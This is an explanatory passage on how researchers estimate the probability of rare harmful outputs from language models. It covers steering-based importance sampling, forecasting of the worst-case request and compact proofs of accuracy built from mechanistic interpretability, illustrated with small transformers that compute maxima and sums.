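Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one in 100 million event can be treated as eight steps, each with a one in ten chance given the one before. The method starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Unlike the text searches, it rarely gives an estimate of zero. It is also less biased than combining the parts $a$ and $b$, which tends to overestimate the probability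 of the rarest events. But its errors vary more from one output to another, and some of the activations it considers may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as guarantees.

Both studies used models with one, two or four layers and texts whose tokens were chosen independently. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold for modern models.

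#### Larger models

Researchers can work with larger models if they fix the request and ask only how often random answers to it are harmful. Angell and colleagues add a vector to a model's activations that makes harmful answers more common. They sample from the altered model, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. On models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. But rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't apply to the others.

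Jones and colleagues instead forecast how bad the worst request will be when a model receives many more requests than the testers tried. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ reaches. They found that it often follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where they fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

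Suppose one request in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The left side has fallen by a third, and the formula predicts that it will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in $n$. One request in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

In tests on commercial models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test. All the forecasts assumed that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, but an adversary has no reason to keep to that source.

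The method also needs small probabilities of failure to extrapolate from, and a fixed shortcut may not produce any. The five-column adder always gets a run of four nines right and always gets a run of five wrong, so the probabilities are all zero until the tester finds a failure. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting failures from unreliable behaviour than from a missing concept.

### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

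A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, but this quickly becomes impossible. Checking all $10^{20}$ pairs of 10-digit numbers at a billion sums per second would take more than 3,000 years.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to write shorter proofs by using what they had learned about how a network works. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

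There are only $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers checked them all and compared the exact accuracy with their shorter proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
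| Use the full account of the mechanism (best version) | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, it must also be right on the input that mixes them. The proof takes about four million times less computation than running the network on every input.

The 70.2% in the third row is a lower bound on accuracy, so the network doesn't necessarily fail on the other 29.8% of inputs. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and then assume the worst case for the resulting errors. If ten of these errors are each at most 1, a proof has to allow for a total of 10, although independent errors would usually add up to about 3. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle. With some approximations, the proven accuracy fell to almost zero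 even though the real errors were small.

The obstacle is likely to get worse with more layers, and most networks contain components that these lack. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations of how a network works and cites further work that uses it. But nobody appears to have published such a proof for a large language model's general abilities. One difficulty is that a proof needs an exact definition of the inputs and the correct answers, which exists for sums but not for most questions people ask.

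A search could also still find counterexamples after a network's accuracy has been proven, unless the proven accuracy is 100%. A network with 99.92% accuracy is still wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

### Why correct answers don't identify the method

Even a proof that a model is 100% accurate may not show how it gets its answers. Running the network on every input checks only its outputs, so a lookup table of all 16.8 million answers would also pass.

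The networks in this experiment are too small to contain such a table, because they have only about 8,300 adjustable numbers, far too few to store 16.8 million separate answers. But they could still contain a collection of heuristics that happens to cover every input, just as ten carry rules are enough for all 10-digit sums.

A short proof is better evidence of how a network works than a long one, because it relies on a description of what the network does. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful descriptions tended to prove higher accuracy. If a description left out something important, the proof would have to allow for the worst case there, and the proven accuracy would be low.

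If someone only needs 10-digit sums, a proof that the model gets all of them right is enough, whatever method it uses. The method matters when people expect the model to handle longer sums too, and no search among 10-digit sums can show whether it will.
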